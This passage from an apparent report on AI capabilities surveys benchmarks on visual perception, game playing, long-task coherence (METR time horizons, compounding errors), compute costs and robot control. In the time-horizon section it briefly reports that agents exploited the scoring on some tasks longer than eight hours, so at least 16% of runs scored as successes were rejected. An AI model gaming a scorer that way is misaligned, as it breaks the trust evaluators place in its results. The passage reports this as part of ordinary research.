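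Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models were misreading the grids. They point out that people also struggle when the same puzzle is shown to them as rows of numbers. To test the idea, they had a model describe each image in words before trying to solve the puzzle. The model saw one image at a time, so it couldn't find the rule at this stage by comparing grids. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the original images. Since the rule is as hard to find as before, they attribute any improvement to better perception.

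They also have a stronger model write the descriptions and a weaker one solve the puzzle. If the pair does almost as well as the stronger model alone, the two models probably differ mainly in how well they see.

Finally, they read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to one of four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test image, or applying the rule to it. For instance, a model failed at seeing the examples if it placed the yellow cell in the wrong corner, and at inferring the rule if it placed the cell correctly but wrongly inferred that the cell determines the shape's colour. When several steps went wrong, they counted only the earliest.

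### Results on three sets of puzzles

Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of line drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees six scenes in which some objects make a board light up, then predicts how the board will respond to other combinations. Wang, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, for ACRE.

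| Puzzles | Model | Solved from images | Solved with descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% on ACRE when it reasoned from descriptions written by GPT-4o. The better descriptions raised the weaker model's score by 48 points, leaving it 10.5 points behind GPT-4o, which scored 93% working alone from the images.

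The error counts come from checking 50 tasks each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. The table combines the two steps that involve seeing into one count and the two that involve reasoning into another.

| Puzzles and input | Solved | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images | 6 of 50 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, descriptions added | 13 of 50 | 24 | 13 |
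| Bongard-LOGO, images | 62 of 100 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, descriptions added | 73 of 100 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, images | 12 of 50 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions added | 18 of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions added | 41 of 50 | 0 | 9 |

Perception errors account for 103 of the 120 failures when the models were given only images. But counting only the earliest error misses some reasoning failures, because when a model misreads the grid, we can't tell from its answer whether it could have found the rule. When the models wrote their own descriptions of the images, perception errors fell by 41, but total failures fell by only 24 because reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34.

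The same counts give a rough estimate of how GPT-4o would score with perfect perception. On Mini-ARC with descriptions, it read 26 of the 50 puzzles correctly and solved 13 of those. If the puzzles it misread are no harder to reason about, perfect perception would raise its score to about 50%. Perfect reasoning with its original perception would raise its score from 12% to only 22%, because it read 11 puzzles correctly from the images. Perception therefore limited GPT-4o more than reasoning did on these puzzles, although its reasoning was also far from good.

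Writing the descriptions may also have involved some of the reasoning. The instructions directed the model's attention to objects, colours and shapes, and the puzzles' rules are about those features. A grid described as a green L-shape and a yellow cell suggests far fewer rules than 25 coloured squares do. Writing a description also gives the model more computation before it answers, which could help even if the description contained no useful information. Wang, Huang and colleagues did not compare their descriptions with equally long but uninformative text, which would have separated the two effects.

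### Factory parts

Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from about 12,000 images of nuts, screws, washers and other manufactured parts. They tested 18 models on finding parts that don't belong in a batch or don't fit an assembly, and on classifying surface damage. Given photographs and no examples, the best model found the wrong part in a batch 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and in an assembly 58% of the time, compared with 29.5% for guessing.

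To find out why the models failed, Jian and colleagues tested five of them on visual grounding, which here means matching letter labels in a picture to positions. Four of the five found the position of a given letter at least 97.6% of the time. When given a part in one picture, the same four named the letter of the corresponding part in another 79% to 89% of the time. The researchers argue that a model that can do this but can't say which part is wrong must lack knowledge of manufacturing.

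Another test suggests that the models also had trouble seeing fine detail. Each model received a list of the parts in an assembly and had to name the one that was missing. Four models got 75% to 91% right, where guessing would get 23%. But when the missing part was a flat washer, they got only 23% to 60%. They noticed that a washer was missing but couldn't tell which kind. Jian and colleagues classify this as missing knowledge, because the models had located the parts correctly. Yet flat washers and spring washers have visibly different shapes, and someone with no factory experience could quickly learn to tell them apart.

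Lack of knowledge is an even weaker explanation for the models' errors on surface damage. The models had to tell cracks, cuts, dents and deformations from undamaged surfaces in three views of a scanned part. The best score was 28% without examples and 47% with solved examples, where guessing would give 20%. Jian and colleagues name understanding shape as another weakness. Their grounding test rules out one failure of perception, not knowing where the labelled parts are, but gives little evidence of how well the models see the parts themselves.

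They also found that solved examples helped consistently while pictures of correct assemblies did not, and they take this as a sign that the models needed to learn the logic of the task. On assemblies in photographs, though, the difference is small. Correct pictures raised the scores of 12 of the 18 models, and solved examples raised the scores of 15. The best model went from 58.1% to 70.6% with pictures and to 71.5% with solved examples.

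After training on the task with screws, a model with 3 billion parameters nearly doubled its score at finding the wrong nut in a batch, which brought it level with a model 78 times its size. The weakness therefore takes little compute to repair, but the training could have taught the model what to look for, how to use what it saw, or both.

### Facts spread across text, speech and diagrams

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) made seeing as easy as they could. Their questions combine simple facts, such as "Bob is curious", with rules, such as "Curious people are purple". The rules are always in text, while the facts come as text, synthetic speech or a diagram with the words written on it. The researchers tested four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per condition. These are the average accuracies in two of their six arrangements.

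| Facts given | All in text | All in speech | All in diagrams | Spread across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One useful fact, others irrelevant | 94.5% | 74.7% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Three facts, all needed | 94.6% | 82.4% | 73.2% | 52.0% |

When all three facts were needed, spreading them across formats gave a lower score than presenting them all in any single format. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, scored at least 87.5% in each format separately and 49.9% when it had to combine them. If the models had only seen or heard some facts badly, the score for the spread-out facts should have fallen between those for the best and worst single formats.

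The models also identified the facts almost perfectly when that was their only task. Their reasoning was 94.5% accurate on text, so if recognition and reasoning were independent stages, the models should have answered about 94% of the diagram questions correctly. They answered 65.3% correctly. Asking them to list all the facts before reasoning recovered much of the loss. Wang, Hou and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise facts and could reason, but did badly when they had to do both at once.

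They also found that the models weighed their sources poorly. With irrelevant facts present, Baichuan-Omni was 94.8% accurate from text and 60.2% from diagrams. Yet when the text, speech and diagram supported different answers, it followed the diagram 49% of the time and the text 34%. The bias seems to arise early in the network, because making the models spread their attention more evenly in the first four layers improved their accuracy, while the same change in later layers had little effect.

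This makes the puzzle results harder to interpret, because both teams used nearly the same remedy. Wang, Huang and colleagues had models describe images before reasoning and took the improvement as evidence of poor perception. In *Compose and Fuse*, separating the two tasks helped models whose perception was already nearly perfect. So the improvement on the puzzles alone doesn't show that perception was at fault. Reading the models' reasoning doesn't fully settle the question either. A model might describe a grid correctly when that is its only task but misdescribe it while also searching for a rule, and a researcher would record that as a perception error.

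The ACRE experiment with two models is better evidence of poor perception. In both versions, LLaVA-1.5 reasoned in a separate step after the images had been described, and its score rose from 34.5% with its own descriptions to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. The difficulty in combining tasks may also be limited to small models. The diagrams in *Compose and Fuse* contain printed words, so its results are weak evidence about pictures that are hard to recognise.

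### Games with the state supplied as text

Games allow a more direct test, because software can read the game's state and write it out for the model. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on text descriptions of six games, then added a picture of the current screen and repeated every game except TextWorld, which is text-only. These are the average percentages of each game that the models completed.

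| Model | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The second condition still included the text, so a model could have ignored the image and done no worse. GPT-4o's ten-point fall therefore shows that the image interfered with its use of facts it already had. The models in *Compose and Fuse* showed the same weakness, losing 5.7 points of accuracy when speech and a diagram repeated a fact already given in text.

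Gemini 1.5 Pro's improvement with images is probably not real. Its text average of 21.0 includes a zero on TextWorld, where Google's software blocked the prompts as unsafe. The average with images, 25.8, may leave that game out. If so, the comparable text average is 25.2, which is almost the same.

Supplying the facts did not make these models good players. On NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview working from text, got through about 1.6% of the game. Models often died from eating rotten food, although they described it as dangerous when Paglieri and colleagues asked in a separate conversation. These are failures of integration, because the model has both the observation and the relevant knowledge but doesn't use them together.

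*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found larger benefits from replacing the picture with text. It tested 13 models on six games, including Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For the four games played on a grid, it could replace the screen with a table from the game's own data, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". Among models that accept images, 40% of runs without help failed to beat random play, compared with 13% of runs with help.

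That help also included a memory of recent moves and of lessons from earlier mistakes, so better information about the screen wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) tested the two kinds of help separately on four games. Supplying the state helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, where the exact positions of shapes matter. Memory mattered more in Candy Crush and in 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles. The stage that limits a model can therefore differ between two grid games that look equally simple.

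### Programs that play from the screen

Most game tests, including VideoGameBench, show the model the screen and ask for one action at a time. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program that plays the game by itself. One part of the program extracts facts from the screen, another turns them into useful functions, such as one that checks whether it is safe to jump, and a third chooses the moves. For the main results, the researchers supplied correct versions of the first two parts, so that a model's score depended only on its strategy. They rescaled the scores on each of 16 browser games so that the worst score by any of the 13 models became 0 and the best became 1.

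The average was 0.335, which is low even though one of these models sets the standard for each game. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, no model's program averaged more than one point. These models had trouble with strategy even when they didn't have to see.

When two of the models had to use their own code to read the screen, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 0.255 to 0.013 and Qwen 3.6 Plus's fell from 0.600 to 0.052. GPT-5.6 Luna's code had read the facts with 79% accuracy, but a program that plays in real time makes hundreds of decisions, and a single misread obstacle can end the game. The errors also grew in later steps. In one throwing game, code that read the screen with 74% accuracy led to functions that were right only 3% of the time.

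The models themselves may be better at seeing than at writing code to read the screen. Tong and colleagues also let Qwen 3.6 Plus look at the screen every tenth of a second, and it scored 0.357, about seven times its score with its own screen-reading code. Writing a vision program for an unfamiliar game is harder than looking at it. But looking took far more computation, about 2.3 million tokens per game compared with 27,000 for writing the program.

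Some of the functions that the researchers supplied, such as one that reports whether a jump is safe, did much of the deciding as well as the seeing. When Tong and colleagues removed such functions, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell to 0.036 and Qwen 3.6 Plus's to 0.120. So the fall to 0.013 and 0.052 can't all be due to perception, since those programs also relied on functions that the models had written.

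### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

On ARC puzzles, the gap that started this argument has largely closed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning program in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The competition supplies its grids as lists of numbers, so the programs never had to interpret pixels. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from better reasoning and search, so reasoning had been a serious limit too, at least on the harder puzzles.

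*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, in which several copies of an open language model each write and test programs that transform grids, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, in twelve hours on four graphics chips. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many small design choices.

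ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. The games were the same in both conditions, so the 37-point difference comes almost entirely from what the model could remember rather than what it could see.

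ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state. *lmgame-Bench* had supplied earlier models with this kind of structured description, but GPT-6 Astra produced its own. With notes only, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions, and its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7%.

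Later models show a similar dependence on memory.

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A score of 100% rules out a bottleneck in either perception or reasoning on these games. However, their simple graphics make them a weak test of fine vision, and the harder visual tests do not include the leading models. The newest models in *FORGE* include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Tong and colleagues published in late November 2026 but did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The leading models have since overtaken those that produced Tong and colleagues' results and the low scores on surface damage, so how much of those gaps remains is unknown.

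## Keeping behaviour coherent over long tasks

The best models can now finish every level of ARC-AGI-3, as long as the surrounding software preserves their reasoning between moves. Most paid work lasts much longer than a puzzle game, and an agent that can do any single step well may still fail at the whole job. For example, an agent might have to move a shop's records from one database to another. On the 12th step it copies a column wrongly, and everything it does afterwards builds on the mistake. By the 80th step it has lost track of which tables it has already moved. On the 150th it finds that the new database lacks a feature the plan relied on, but it continues with the old plan.

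### Compounding errors

The simplest model of such failures assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps the agent can complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
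|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. In 2023 Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step gains only half a point on a single-step test, but it can complete tasks twice as long.

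Real agents can do better than the formula implies because they can repair many of their mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent with 99% reliability per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong permanently, and it has about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Agents can also do worse than the formula implies if their errors become more frequent as the task goes on.

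### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, any errors must come from carrying out the plan.

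In tests where Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

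Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though nearly all the smaller ones could do a single step perfectly. The extra parameters therefore made the models more reliable at repeating a step that smaller models could already do. Sampling many answers from one model and taking a majority vote helped only slightly.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could be because the text had grown longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues filled the history with correct answers or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. All the models did worse when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning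 and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, which may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on the deleted material. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checking filled up the context and introduced new errors.

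Reasoning also allowed models to carry out far more steps in one turn. Without it, models with up to a trillion parameters could not add more than about six numbers with 80% success. The next table gives the results with reasoning. Its last column gives the reliability of each step after any corrections the model made, inferred using the constant-error formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied reliability per step |
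|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ in reliability by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the first completed 18 times as many steps.

Adding numbers is far simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, and estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These estimates are judgements, though, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to try.

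### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where no reliable times exist. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time, the curve can be written as

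P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than that. The hired professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares their times with those of a new employee or freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the code.

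The results show that independent mistakes are not the main cause of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant risk of a mistake per minute, six attempts at one task would all have ended the same way only about 3% to 7% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures must therefore have come from something particular to the task that it could not do, or could not recover from, on any attempt.

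### The growth of time horizons

In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates below come from *How to game the METR plot*, METR's page, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
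|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The last row is based on METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, it puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an earlier fit of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

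The individual estimates have become less certain as the horizons have grown. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. It has since added longer tasks, so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks over eight hours, because the agent had exploited the scoring.

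The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate, but this remains untested.

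Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons may therefore have overstated progress while they were rising from a few minutes to 30, though all the models in the table are already past that point.

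### Software and visual computer use

METR's tasks are mostly programming, but in July 2025 its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measurement to other kinds of work. Time horizons for software and reasoning ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes, according to PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but growing at a similar rate. In a preliminary version of the comparison, they were about 100 times shorter.

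The computer-use figure in that version came from OSWorld, a set of simple tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people complete about 73% of them, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%.

Other results in the preliminary comparison count against the obvious explanation, poor perception. Answering questions about videos and driving a Tesla both depend on vision, yet their horizons were roughly the same as those for software. The long horizon for video is weak evidence about acting, though, because a person needs an hour to watch an hour of video, while a model can take it in and answer in a single step.

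The interface may explain more. A person using a mouse does something every few seconds, so even a two-minute chore has many steps. If a chore takes 20 clicks and keystrokes, an agent that gets 96% of them right will complete only 44% of such chores. A programming agent can write in one action what would take a person an hour, and METR gives this as a main reason why agents finish faster than people. A programming task can therefore give an agent far fewer chances to go wrong than a mouse-and-keyboard task that takes a person just as long.

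Training data probably matter as well, since there is much more public code than click-by-click records of people using desktop programs. METR's comparison cannot separate these causes because it used different tasks in each domain. Separating them would require giving an agent the same desktop tasks once with a text list of what is on the screen, and again with typed commands instead of a mouse. Researchers have used the text-list method with games.

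If the growth rates are the same, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the latest rate. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The compute used by a long task

In a transformer layer of width D, applying the weights takes 24D² FLOP per token, and attending to n earlier tokens takes another 4nD (both counted earlier). The two are equal when n is 6D, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. Over a task of T tokens, attention in a model with L layers takes 2DLT² FLOP, which grows with the square of the task's length.

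The following totals are for a model with 80 layers of that width, or 64 billion parameters. They assume that the model stores its intermediate results instead of recomputing them for each token.

| Tokens in the task | FLOP for the weights | FLOP for looking back | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
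| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

A task with 100 times as many tokens takes about 1,000 times as much compute. A million tokens is a realistic length for a task, since Qwen 3.6 Plus used 2.3 million per browser game when it played by looking at the screen.

Software can avoid most of this increase by regularly replacing the history with a short summary. Summarising every 50,000 tokens would cut the compute for the million-token task to about a seventh, not counting the compute used to write the summaries. But a summary leaves things out, which is probably why GPT-6 Astra did worse on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes. Designers can also use kinds of attention that need less compute. In Sinha and colleagues' test of steps per turn, Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with a method meant for long texts, completed more steps than larger models that use standard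 attention alone.

An H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 10^15 FLOP per second at best. At 40% of that speed, it would take an hour to do the million-token task. Suppose the chip costs $10 an hour, which is a high price, and a skilled person costs $50 an hour, or $2,000 for a week. The model could then use 200 times as much compute as that task needs before it cost as much as a week of the person's work. That would pay for about 15 million tokens in one unbroken history, or about 1.5 billion if the model summarised its history every 50,000 tokens.

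The true margin is smaller. The most capable models may cost more to run than this one. A model at its 50% time horizon also needs two attempts on average to succeed, and someone has to check whether each one worked. Even so, the calculation suggests that the cost of compute alone does not make long tasks unaffordable, provided the software keeps the history short.

### Long games of Pokémon

In 2025 Anthropic live-streamed its Claude model playing *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game that takes most players a few dozen hours. Ege Erdil pointed out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Claude knew a lot about the game from the internet and could probably have told a stuck player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave near the beginning. Yet when Claude played, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Patel replied that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions,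 and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

Claude played with the help of software that gave it screenshots, a place to keep notes, and functions for pressing buttons and walking to a chosen spot. The game was far too long for the model's context, so the history had to be condensed repeatedly.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, *Pokémon Blue*, in May 2025 with considerably more help. An independent developer's software read the game's memory and gave the model a text map of explored areas. It also let the model call on separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Because the software handled part of the perception and much of the memory, the result doesn't measure the model alone. The first complete run took about 800 hours and the second about half as long.

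Google also reported that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans when the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the model copied its past behaviour in general, not just its errors.

### Whether coherence needs far more compute

Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu argued in the same interview that agents would remain limited for many years. Besiroglu said that the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade, and that roughly every three orders had brought one major new ability, such as complex games, language, or abstract reasoning. He thought coherence over long tasks, autonomy, and a full understanding of images and sound might each need about three more, but only three or four more in total seemed possible before AI took up a sizeable share of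 the world's output.

Patel objected that reasoning had also seemed hard until developers added it with about 1% more compute. Besiroglu answered that it took so little compute only because of everything built before it, and that the same might be true of agency after years of further work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a different discussion, in which Matthew Barnett thought agency could be the next ability that developers achieve quickly, perhaps through large-scale reinforcement learning aimed at it.

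Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that running AI able to automate all remote work would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as models took on longer tasks with more kinds of input. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

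Time horizons have since grown faster than Besiroglu's estimate would suggest. Between March 2025 and November 2026 they rose about 40-fold, from an hour to a working week. At its historical rate of about one order of magnitude a year, training compute would have grown by less than two orders of magnitude in that time, and he had expected further growth in compute to become harder. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but had decided by March that this was much too low.

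The growth could still slow. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of spending on compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Erdil's argument about running costs is harder to dismiss. METR observed that agents are typically several times faster than people, which fits his figure of less than tenfold. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, which Erdil said at the time made them unlike real research. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

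Evidence from workplaces supports him on this point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

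Work of this kind also involves vague instructions, unwritten background knowledge and judgement about what matters, and a model can get any of these wrong even on a short task. Models' shortfall at work therefore doesn't support the claim that coherence needs a thousand times more training compute. On well-specified software tasks, models have become coherent over a working week without that increase.

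## Controlling a robot's body

A robot carrying a full glass has to compute its movements quickly because the glass keeps tilting while the robot computes, whereas a coding agent can take a minute over its next command because the files it is working on will not change. Moravec grouped mobility with perception as the abilities that are hardest to give a machine, and both have been evolving for far longer than reasoning. Even so, motor control does not fit neatly into either perception or integration.

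To pick up a glass, a robot has to locate the rim to within millimetres, many times a second. Each action it chooses is a set of continuous quantities, such as a target angle for every joint, rather than one of 18 joystick moves. Perception and action also form a loop. Each movement changes what the cameras see and what the fingers press on, so the next command has to correct the errors of the last one. The precision required depends on the task. Rivière and Denain point out in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

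Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimate in *Claude plays robotics* (2026) that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

The rate at which a robot needs commands limits the size of the model. At 83 commands a second, each command has to be ready in 12 milliseconds. If the robot has three cameras that produce 256 tokens each, the model has to process about 800 tokens per command, including a short instruction. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak does about 4.8 × 10^12 FLOP in 12 milliseconds. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough to run a model with 3 billion parameters. A larger model has to process camera images less often, and something else has to generate the movements in between.

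### The Rubik's cube hand

In 2019 OpenAI built a system, with unusually separate stages, that solved a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. A conventional algorithm, with no learning, worked out which faces to turn. One neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, moved the fingers. The simulator varied the friction, the size of the cube and other physical properties, over a wider range as the network improved, so that the real hand would be one more variation on the conditions it had trained in.

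Training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The best version then solved the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and scrambles that needed 15 turns in 60%. Each figure comes from only ten attempts. Sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned, so the system relied on cameras for only part of its perception.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the simulator. Choosing the turns takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. Nearly all the compute therefore went into seeing and moving, so Moravec was right about the proportions on this task. But planning took so little compute because people had already worked out a method for solving the cube and written it down. The total was small for 2019. OpenAI Five took nearly 80 times as much compute to learn strategy in Dota 2, and the image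 classifier Noisy Student took about 30 times as much.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

Most robots that handle varied objects now run a single large network, or two connected ones, instead of separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. A common design is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a pretrained vision-language model and adds a part that produces movements. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) describes an influential example that has folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

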